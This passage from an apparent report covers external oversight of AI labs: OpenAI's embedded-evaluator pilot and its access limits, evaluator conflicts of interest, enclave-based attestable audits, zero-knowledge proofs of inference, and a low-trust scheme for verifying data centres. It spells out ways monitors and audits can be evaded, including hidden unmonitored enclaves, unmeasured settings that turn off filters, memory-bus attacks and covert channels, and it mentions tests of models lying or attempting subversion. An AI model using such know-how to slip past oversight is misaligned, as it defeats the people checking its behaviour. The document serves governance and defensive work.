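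Under a stricter restriction, Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that a released model lied in 2 percent of tests and an internal one lied in 20 percent, the public report would contain only the first figure. METR, by contrast, was able to tell the public how benchmark scores had risen across Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones.

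Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee would therefore see the 20 percent in the example. This is useful if its members are willing to act on such a figure, but the terms Transluce lists don't require them to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions, or if evaluators have too little access or too few resources.

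OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In auditing, a cooling-off period usually stops someone from moving between the auditor and a client until some time has passed. Barring assessors from joining OpenAI for a time would protect the assessment's independence by reducing the temptation to please a future employer. AI developers might also want to keep assessors from joining competitors, for commercial reasons. A ban on joining Anthropic, for example, would mostly protect OpenAI's secrets, because an assessor who has seen how OpenAI trains its models would be valuable to a competitor.

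### Who the assessors can talk to

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who knows about a serious problem may be the least willing to let the company know about the meeting.

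Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", which is unrelated to the signed statements that hardware produces. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found a week missing from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

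It is reasonable to check what employees say, because people misremember and a remark over lunch is weak evidence for a serious accusation. But the rule lets the audited party decide whether some of the evidence is usable. A better rule might let Apollo publish the remark alongside OpenAI's denial, so that readers could weigh both.

Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack. When Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review its risk assessment, it gave the model access to internal Slack channels, so at least one developer has thought such messages useful in a review. Slack access could also help with the completeness problem, because an employee's complaint about a failed test might reveal one that OpenAI had left off its list.

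OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. That may well be true of METR's access to the largest training run, but Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

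### Three researchers lose their jobs

In the autumn, before the pilot began, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. According to *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety evaluator without following established procedures.

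The three responded with a joint open letter saying they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the pilot, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access, instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

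Outsiders can't tell whether the three broke OpenAI's rules without knowing what they shared and what they were allowed to share. Even if outsiders knew that, they still couldn't tell whether the rules were good. A developer can't let every employee decide which secrets to share, and assessors need the developer to keep some things confidential, such as unpublished test questions. But employees can see from the firings that they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator in the wrong way, and some will say as little as possible even when the rules allow more.

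Korbak's criticism of the pilot deserves some caution because he had just lost his job at OpenAI, but he knew from experience what outside investigators ask for and what the company gives them. Transluce's description of its own terms supports his main point, even though Transluce had good reason to preserve its relationship with OpenAI.

### How much of one model?

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

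If Chen means that more access will come later, both statements could be true. However, OpenAI's November announcement had already divided Apollo's work into two stages. For the first stage, it promised access to selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and training records, which is much more than one part of one model's training.

This access would also be too little to assess the four claims. Apollo might learn something about whether training encourages subversion, at least for that model, but it couldn't learn whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. In a memo, Nightingale also judged the access insufficient to assess the claims and less than OpenAI had announced.

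According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It still went ahead after OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between breaking its agreement and publishing a report that looked broader than it was.

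Apollo's right to complain doesn't give it the missing access. Talks were ongoing as of December 5, and OpenAI could decide how much access to give an assessor that had just embarrassed it.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

OpenAI was right that embedded evaluations had no agreed standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published one for outside evaluations in general. That standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. Its independence provisions cover control by the developer, payment, equity, simultaneous employment, editorial control and disclosure. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, another evaluator, were early adopters, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

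On September 18, six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that applies similar ideas to embedding. It has more than a hundred signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many of the other signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, and they would gain work and access if developers agreed to the conditions. They are therefore not neutral about how much access evaluators should get, though that doesn't make their conditions wrong.

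On **control**, the letter's signatories want no leading AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. Judging by the published terms, Apollo and Transluce seem to meet this condition. The signatories also don't want evaluators to have "other significant commercial business" with these companies. If Mowshowitz is right that Goodfire is in effect a contractor, Goodfire would have the most difficulty of the four meeting this second condition.

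The signatories rule out any payment or other reward that depends on the findings, but not flat fees. A developer could therefore pay its assessor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform there, and still meet the condition. Transluce is stricter and refuses all payment. But the signatories also want evaluators to have funding that will continue after an unflattering report, which a developer's fee can't guarantee.

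Under the letter, the evaluator has full editorial control, apart from a time-limited redaction process. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is much broader, since almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. The letter's process would not cover the ban on results about internal models unless OpenAI could show that every such result threatened one of those interests.

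The pilot does best on disclosure. The letter's signatories want evaluators to disclose their methods, access, evaluation terms and conflicts of interest. Transluce published its main terms three days before OpenAI's announcement. It also has access to a board committee, as the letter recommends.

The pilot most clearly fails the letter's condition on access, which calls for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees and candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce accepted terms that it openly said were weaker. Transluce may have judged a limited pilot better than none, especially as it hopes for broader access in 2027. An evaluator that holds out for better terms also risks losing the work to one that doesn't, so the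 conditions will have little force until many evaluators refuse to work without them or a regulator requires them.

### Ties the conditions can miss

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman has raised objections about past jobs, pending job offers, stakes held by competitors, family ties, donors' holdings and the use of future access as leverage. Rules about ownership and pay can miss all of these.

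A rule against working for OpenAI while assessing it doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or has an offer to start there next month. The pending offer is the more serious problem. A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or angry with them, but someone with an offer could lose money by displeasing the company. The same can be true of a whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The letter bars evaluators that AI companies own, but not ones they have tried to buy. Goodfire's refusal is good evidence that it cares about more than money, but its owners know that OpenAI might make another offer.

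Financial ties to competitors create the opposite bias. An assessor with shares in Anthropic could profit from a damaging report on OpenAI. The letter's ban on ownership covers any leading AI company, so Anthropic couldn't own an organisation that assesses OpenAI. But the ban applies only to organisations, not to shares that their staff own. A rise in the value of those shares could arguably count as a "reward contingent on the evaluator's findings", though this reading would be hard to enforce because share prices move for many reasons.

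METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it accepted free use of AI models from Anthropic for its study there. Working with both companies could make METR less dependent on either, since losing one would not end its work, but it could also make METR reluctant to criticise one more than the other. The letter's partial remedy is for developers to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has embedded four evaluators but gave them mostly different tasks, so readers will rarely be able to compare two answers to the same question.

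Family ties and donors' holdings fall under the letter's general requirement to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Its signatories don't name either, whereas accountants' codes have specific rules on family. A general requirement works only if the evaluator recognises the conflict. An assessor will probably think to mention a husband who works at OpenAI. An evaluator is less likely to think of mentioning a foundation that pays a third of its salaries and holds shares in a rival, and may not even know what the foundation owns. Requiring evaluators to ask their large donors about such holdings would help.

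Future access is the hardest of these ties to remove. The signatories want protection from lawsuits and other retaliation for unflattering findings, but a developer can punish an assessor by not inviting it back. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how this might happen. The two sides intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to offer for the second. Italian mayors had similar power over their towns' auditors before the reform.

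Evaluators can address some of these problems by publishing the terms they work under. Transluce publishes a policy on its independence and will document its working conditions. If a developer gave it less access in a later agreement, after a critical report, readers could compare the two sets of terms. The comparison wouldn't prove retaliation, but the developer would have to explain the change in public.

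### Who would be left to do the work

Strict rules on all these ties could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The field is small, and a rule barring anyone who had ever worked for a leading developer would exclude people who know where a training run can go wrong and which records to ask for.

The equity rule that Brundage and colleagues proposed is a compromise. It bars only lead auditors from holding shares and relies on disclosure for the rest of the team. The lead auditor has the most influence over the conclusion, so the rule removes the most dangerous conflict while losing the least expertise. But a junior member who decides which transcripts to read can also affect the result, and readers can't tell from a disclosure whether that happened.

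The shortage of specialists is a weaker argument against banning shareholders from a small team than from the whole profession. If half of all qualified specialists owned shares in OpenAI, a team of six chosen without regard to shares would include at least one shareholder 63 times in 64, so a total ban would often change who could take part. But even if only forty people were suitable, the ban would leave twenty for the six places. It would become impractical if one of the tasks required a skill that only two or three people had, and they all owned shares.

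Assessors can sell shares or turn down a job offer before an assessment begins, although selling shares in a private company may take longer because the company often has to approve the sale. They can't undo a past job or a family tie. A stricter version of the proposal could therefore ban everyone on the team from holding shares in, or pending job offers from, the audited company or its competitors, and require them to disclose past jobs and family ties. If an assessor's past job is directly relevant, for example because they helped design the monitor under review, a colleague could judge that part.

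Such a rule would exclude fewer people than a ban on all ties. However, OpenAI would still control the assessors' access, even if none of them had ties to the company or owned any shares.

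## Attestable Audits: running the test inside sealed hardware

An assessor with no financial ties to OpenAI would still have to test OpenAI's models on OpenAI's computers, because developers rarely hand their models over. But if the assessor sends the test to the developer, the questions can end up in training data, even by accident, and later models can learn the answers and score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

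A developer can promise not to keep an auditor's test questions, but the auditor can't check that the promise is kept. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer send its model and the auditor its questions, both encrypted, to a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. The hardware then runs the test and signs a statement about the result.

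### How the hardware identifies its software

The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Normally, a computer's operator can read everything in its memory, including a customer's data. A chip with an enclave encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operator sees only scrambled data. Early enclaves could hold only small, specially written programs, but newer ones can hold a whole simulated computer with its own operating system, which is enough to run an AI model.

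The auditor also needs to know which program is inside, since a sealed program could still send the test questions to the developer. Attestation provides this information:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash.
2. The chip combines the hashes into a record called a measurement.
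3. The chip signs the measurement, along with a random number from the auditor, using a secret key that only that chip has. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.

If the enclave's software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it and work out the expected measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose substituted software. Rebuilding does not solve Thompson's compiler problem, though. A compromised compiler can insert malicious code that does not appear in the source, and everyone who rebuilds with that compiler would get the same measurement.

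### From the model to the registry

Before an audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first sends it, encrypted, to a separate enclave that makes a compressed copy by rounding the weights. That enclave signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The audit itself then runs as follows:

1. A fresh enclave starts and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
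2. The enclave publishes an attestation covering its software and its public key. The developer and the auditor each check it.
3. The developer encrypts the model and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a walled-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the enclave's other software.
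5. The test produces one overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test.
6. The enclave publishes the result and the statement in a public registry, then shuts down.

Limiting the output to one result protects both sides, because a single score is too small to leak a model's weights or a list of questions. The fifth step of the paper's pseudocode mistakenly signs only the two hashes, although the text says the signature also covers the result. A real system would have to sign the result too, or someone could publish a false score with a genuine signature.

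The registry also holds the enclave's software and build instructions, but not the model or the test. (It needs outside witnesses, so that its operator can't quietly delete an entry.)

The last stage guards against a developer showing auditors one model and giving customers another. The model that customers use also runs in an enclave, which fetches the audit's statements from the registry before the model starts. When the developer loads the model, the enclave computes the model's hash and shuts down if it doesn't match the one in the registry. The customer's software checks the attestation, then sends the encrypted question. The reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the question and the audit score. If the reply is dangerous, the customer can show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

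### Fifteen hours instead of eight minutes

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using enclaves in Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, which they had to compress to fit. The enclave couldn't use a graphics chip, which AI models normally run on, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum), and user messages that included attempts to provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat).

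The table compares the enclave with three set-ups without one. A token is a piece of text, about four characters long in these tests.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
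| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Most of the difference comes from the enclave's lack of a graphics chip. With the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but their figures imply about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 figure is the ratio for four cores without an enclave.

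Graphics chips with enclaves have since made the approach much more practical. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their version at under 5 percent, based on earlier measurements. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), however, reports a delay that users would notice and recommends measuring the overhead separately for each model. Model size was another obstacle, because in 2025 an enclave could include only one graphics chip, and the largest models need several. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes enclaves that cover several Nvidia chips and encrypt the links between them.

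### A secret test of a Google model

The prototype used a public model and public benchmarks, so neither side had confidential material to protect. An earlier pilot, run in 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, had the same limitation. It ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a dataset.

Trask and colleagues report what they believe is the first such test to protect both one organisation's leading-class model and another's private questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the industry group MLCommons supplied unpublished prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content.

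A developer may not want the auditor to read the program that runs its model, but an auditor can't safely approve a program it hasn't read. The pilot's design therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

The enclave ran on an Nvidia chip in Google's cloud, so Google held the machine used to test its own model. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. That condition is reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the result, but Google had one, so the test's independence of position depended on the chip.

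### What a genuine signature leaves open

If the hardware works, an attestation proves that particular code ran on particular inputs. In an audit, this means that nobody swapped the model, skipped the hard questions or edited the score afterwards.

Attestation doesn't show that the test was any good. An enclave will sign a perfect score whether the four hundred medical questions were easy or hard. In the prototype, a small AI model decided which replies were toxic, and the signature would still be valid if that model had misjudged half of them. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 lacked the scenario that mattered, so running it in an enclave would only have produced a signed record of an incomplete test.

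Another weakness is that a developer able to repeat the audit might stop after a lucky run. The first three rows of the table come from the same compressed model, yet its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model generates text. The protocol publishes every result, but its security analysis excludes attacks that block messages, so whoever controls the machine's network connection might be able to keep a bad score out of the registry. New York employers can already hide a bad audit by not publishing it. Requiring each audit to be announced in advance would make a missing result obvious.

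A signed score also doesn't show how the model behaves outside the test. The compressed Llama model scored 7.5 points lower than the original on multiple-choice questions, so a signed statement that one came from the other doesn't make them equivalent. Schnabl and colleagues would still let a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. Even a model with identical weights can behave differently when given new instructions, or access to email and a web browser.

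Small gaps in the measurement can matter just as much. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay written for a fellowship at the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests that these gaps may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. For example, if a setting outside the measured software turns off a safety filter, the operator could change that setting and the attestation would look the same. The essay cites a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, which found many weaknesses of this kind.

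### The chip maker, the firmware and the owner of the machine

With an enclave, an auditor no longer has to trust the developer's staff but does have to trust others, starting with the chip maker. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key, or who can certify a new one, can sign false attestations without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part to accept, especially for a treaty between countries, because a few companies create and certify all the keys.

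An attestable audit also depends on trusting the chip maker's firmware, the built-in software beneath the operating system. Its source is secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them. Flaws do turn up, and AMD issued a fix for one in December 2025, as it explains in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

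Enclaves are weakest against whoever physically holds the machine. In 2025, researchers published several low-cost physical attacks that broke the guarantees of current enclaves. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, one of them worked on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and also undermined attestation on Nvidia's graphics chips. An attacker could run an AI model with no protection while appearing to run it in an enclave.

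According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel responded by repeating that physical attacks of this type are outside what it promises to stop. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In September 2026, The Hacker News reported another attack in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*.

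That position makes sense for the makers' usual customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and guards and locked cages stop most other threats. In an AI audit, the audited party may own the building, so guards and cages may not keep it away from the machine. These attacks also weaken the argument that cheating requires collusion with the chip maker, because the machine's owner could cheat alone.

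The reports name Intel, AMD and Nvidia but not the Amazon enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. However, their prototype depended on Amazon both to supply the hardware and to hold the machine. They suggest running an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But each extra enclave would hold another copy of the model and the test, and breaking any one enclave would expose both.

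Giving control of the machine to someone with no stake in the result would help more. Where that isn't possible, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Aarne notes that precise standards for this don't exist yet.

Customers' own checks can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of connecting to enclaves. A customer could verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine, because the check confirms which software is running but not which machine it is running on.

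### Monitoring inside an enclave

An enclave can run a continuous monitor as well as a one-time audit. Gloria Z proposes this as a way to prevent misuse without mass surveillance. The enclave would run only software that passes every question through a safety filter and keeps a summary of what the model did. An auditor would read the software's source code and check the attestation, but would never see anyone's conversations.

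This would put a software observer in a much stronger position, because the developer could no longer raise its alarm threshold or delete log entries before it read them. It would also prevent the kind of mistake that left Anthropic's biological weapons filters off for eleven months, if the measurement covered the setting that turned them off. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to keep AI conversations private, so companies have a commercial reason to improve the technology.

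The main gap is that an attestation covers only one enclave, not the whole machine or building. The operator could start a second enclave on the same machine with a different model and no monitor, and the first enclave's attestation would still be genuine. Gloria Z estimates how much this could matter in a data centre that has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and hides 1 percent of its capacity. The hidden part would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

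This is the completeness problem again, and better enclaves alone won't solve it. Gloria Z suggests comparing what the operator declares with the building's electricity use and network traffic, and rerunning a random sample of the declared computations. She is more optimistic about the chips themselves. Several projects publish security chip designs that anyone can inspect, and some of these chips are already in commercial products.

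### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly, and reveals nothing else about its inputs. The developer can produce the proof on any machine, even an untrustworthy one, because a false proof will almost certainly fail the check.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model that it can't later change. It then runs the model and encodes every step of the computation in polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x + 1. The verifier checks these at random points instead of repeating the computation. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks one of N possible points at random, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most d/N. With a degree of a million and 10³⁰ possible points,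 that is at most one in 10²⁴.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, the first system of this kind for auditing modern neural networks. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

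The first stage prevents developers from leaving out awkward data, which New York employers can do. If a developer omitted images used in training, the remaining images wouldn't produce the committed weights.

Checking whether a set of about a thousand flower photographs contained a copyright holder's work cost $108. Checking whether a film recommender had suppressed a particular title cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how the recommender would have behaved if it had been trained differently, which required proving the training twice.

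These models were tiny by current standards. The image model had about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, though checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. ZkAudit also reveals the model's general design and doesn't protect against deliberately corrupted training data.

Proving the whole training of a large language model is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how a finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. For a 512-token test, the paper estimates that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate timings for the main operations, not timings of a complete audit.

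The time needed to prove a model run has fallen quickly. An older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a test of 400 medical questions, each using 4,096 tokens, would cost about $26 and take one graphics chip a little over ten hours. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

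However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models, where it can show that a hosting company served the model it advertised.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, and it works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion of them. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia chip, so a 1,024-token passage takes roughly nine seconds. By default, though, each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage, so proving a long answer takes more work. Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's method is sound, but it has only tested the programs that carry out the method, not proved them correct.

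Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model predicted the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 7 to 9 percent of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers too, because otherwise the proof would apply to a model that nobody uses.

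Liang's proof-based protocol also requires the developer to see the test questions, because the developer runs the test itself. It can't change the committed model, but it can train its next model on the questions, so the auditor will need new ones for every audit. An enclave can keep the questions secret, which lets the auditor reuse them as long as nobody breaks the chip's security.

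## Verifying AI computation between parties that share no trusted chip

Enclaves help only if everyone trusts the company that made the chip. If the United States and China agreed to limit their use of AI, each might suspect a chip maker from the other country of helping its government forge attestations. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative, but generating one still takes far more computing power than running the computation it proves.

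*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way for rival countries to check each other's data centres without needing a chip that both trust. Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI, presents it as a working paper and asks experts to point out mistakes. Under the agreement he envisions, each country might promise to run only approved models, even inside its own companies, and never to use them for fraud or covert propaganda.

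Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the audited party is a government working with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the auditor is a similar alliance that wants to steal the models, code and customer data it is supposed to check.

### Why a shared chip doesn't help

Neither side would accept an ordinary software observer on the other's servers, since the servers' owner could tamper with it. Enclaves would offer more protection, but both sides would have to trust the chip maker. Also, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before they are good enough for this kind of oversight.

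If the two parties designed a chip together as a compromise, neither could be sure that the factory had made it to their design. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. According to Cankaya, such a change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. They want to confirm that an object is a warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret, so the instrument has to satisfy both sides. Cankaya says that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. One instrument, CIVET, runs jointly written software on simple hardware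 that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the object passed, but rerunning a large AI model takes far more complex chips.

Nuclear inspections also offer a more encouraging precedent. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design that Cankaya reviewed, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. The inspectors didn't have to trust anything inside the factory, because they could check what came out.

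### One request, from the server to the verdict

Cankaya's design applies this idea to data. The main parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fibre fused together, so light entering one strand leaves through both. It has no transistors or software, and either side can examine it under a microscope. With a splitter on the line, each side can see exactly what the other side's computer sends.

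Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract:

1. The request enters through a monitored cable, and the reply leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, captures both.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic. It doesn't sort the traffic by customer, because a simpler device is easier to check.
3. The hashes leave by optical fibre. A splitter gives each side a copy, and each side records when its copy arrived.
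4. The audited party computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. A one-way link carries its choice to the evaluation environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre.
6. The audited party gives these computers the original traffic, along with the model and settings that produced the reply.
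7. Each side's computer checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the new reply with the recorded one. It also screens the exchange for banned uses.
8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the building, with a copy for each side.

The audited party can't invent a harmless request after learning which request the auditor has picked, because the auditor already holds the hash of the real one. The auditor's computer reads the contract and the model, but the people who built the computer see only the verdict.

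*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for the gateway that contains the tap. Each packet of internet traffic carries technical labels, some of which must be random numbers so that outsiders can't hijack the connection. Anyone who chose those numbers alone could use them to send coded messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each side picks a number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100, with a 1 wherever the two digits differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.

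The table shows who would build each part and how the other side would notice tampering.

| Part | Who builds it | Who might corrupt it | What would catch this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Any supplier | Either side | Both sides inspect them and can send them to a laboratory at short notice |
| Tap that computes the hashes | The auditor, ideally with duplicates from other supply chains | The auditor, to leak secrets, or the audited party, to forge hashes | The audited party recomputes every hash. Duplicate taps and inspections guard against forgery |
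| Device that forwards the hashes | The audited party | The audited party, to change them | A splitter returns a copy to the auditor's equipment, which compares it with the original |
| Stored traffic and manifest | The audited party | The audited party | The traffic must match hashes that the auditor already holds |
| Evaluation computers | Each side and a third party build one each | The builder, or someone who breaks into it | No verdict leaves unless the computers agree |
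| Fast AI chips for rerunning models | Ordinary manufacturers | Anyone in the supply chain | A simpler trusted device withholds the recorded answer from the chip and does the comparison itself |
| Sensors around the servers | The auditor | Either side | Both sides test them, and guards watch who enters and what they touch |

The evaluation computers protect each other only if they don't share a weakness. Wheeler's second compiler had to meet the same condition, and Cankaya wants separately sourced parts and little shared code. The audited party's computer could block a damaging verdict by outputting a different one, but any mismatch triggers an investigation. A computer could also create mismatches on purpose to send its owner a signal, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

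The design also depends on physical security, since a tap can't record traffic that leaves by another route. The auditor would use sensors to look for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, and cameras or guards would watch the building. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold hidden communication below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate it. That rate is too slow to move a large model out in any reasonable time.

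### Running the computation again

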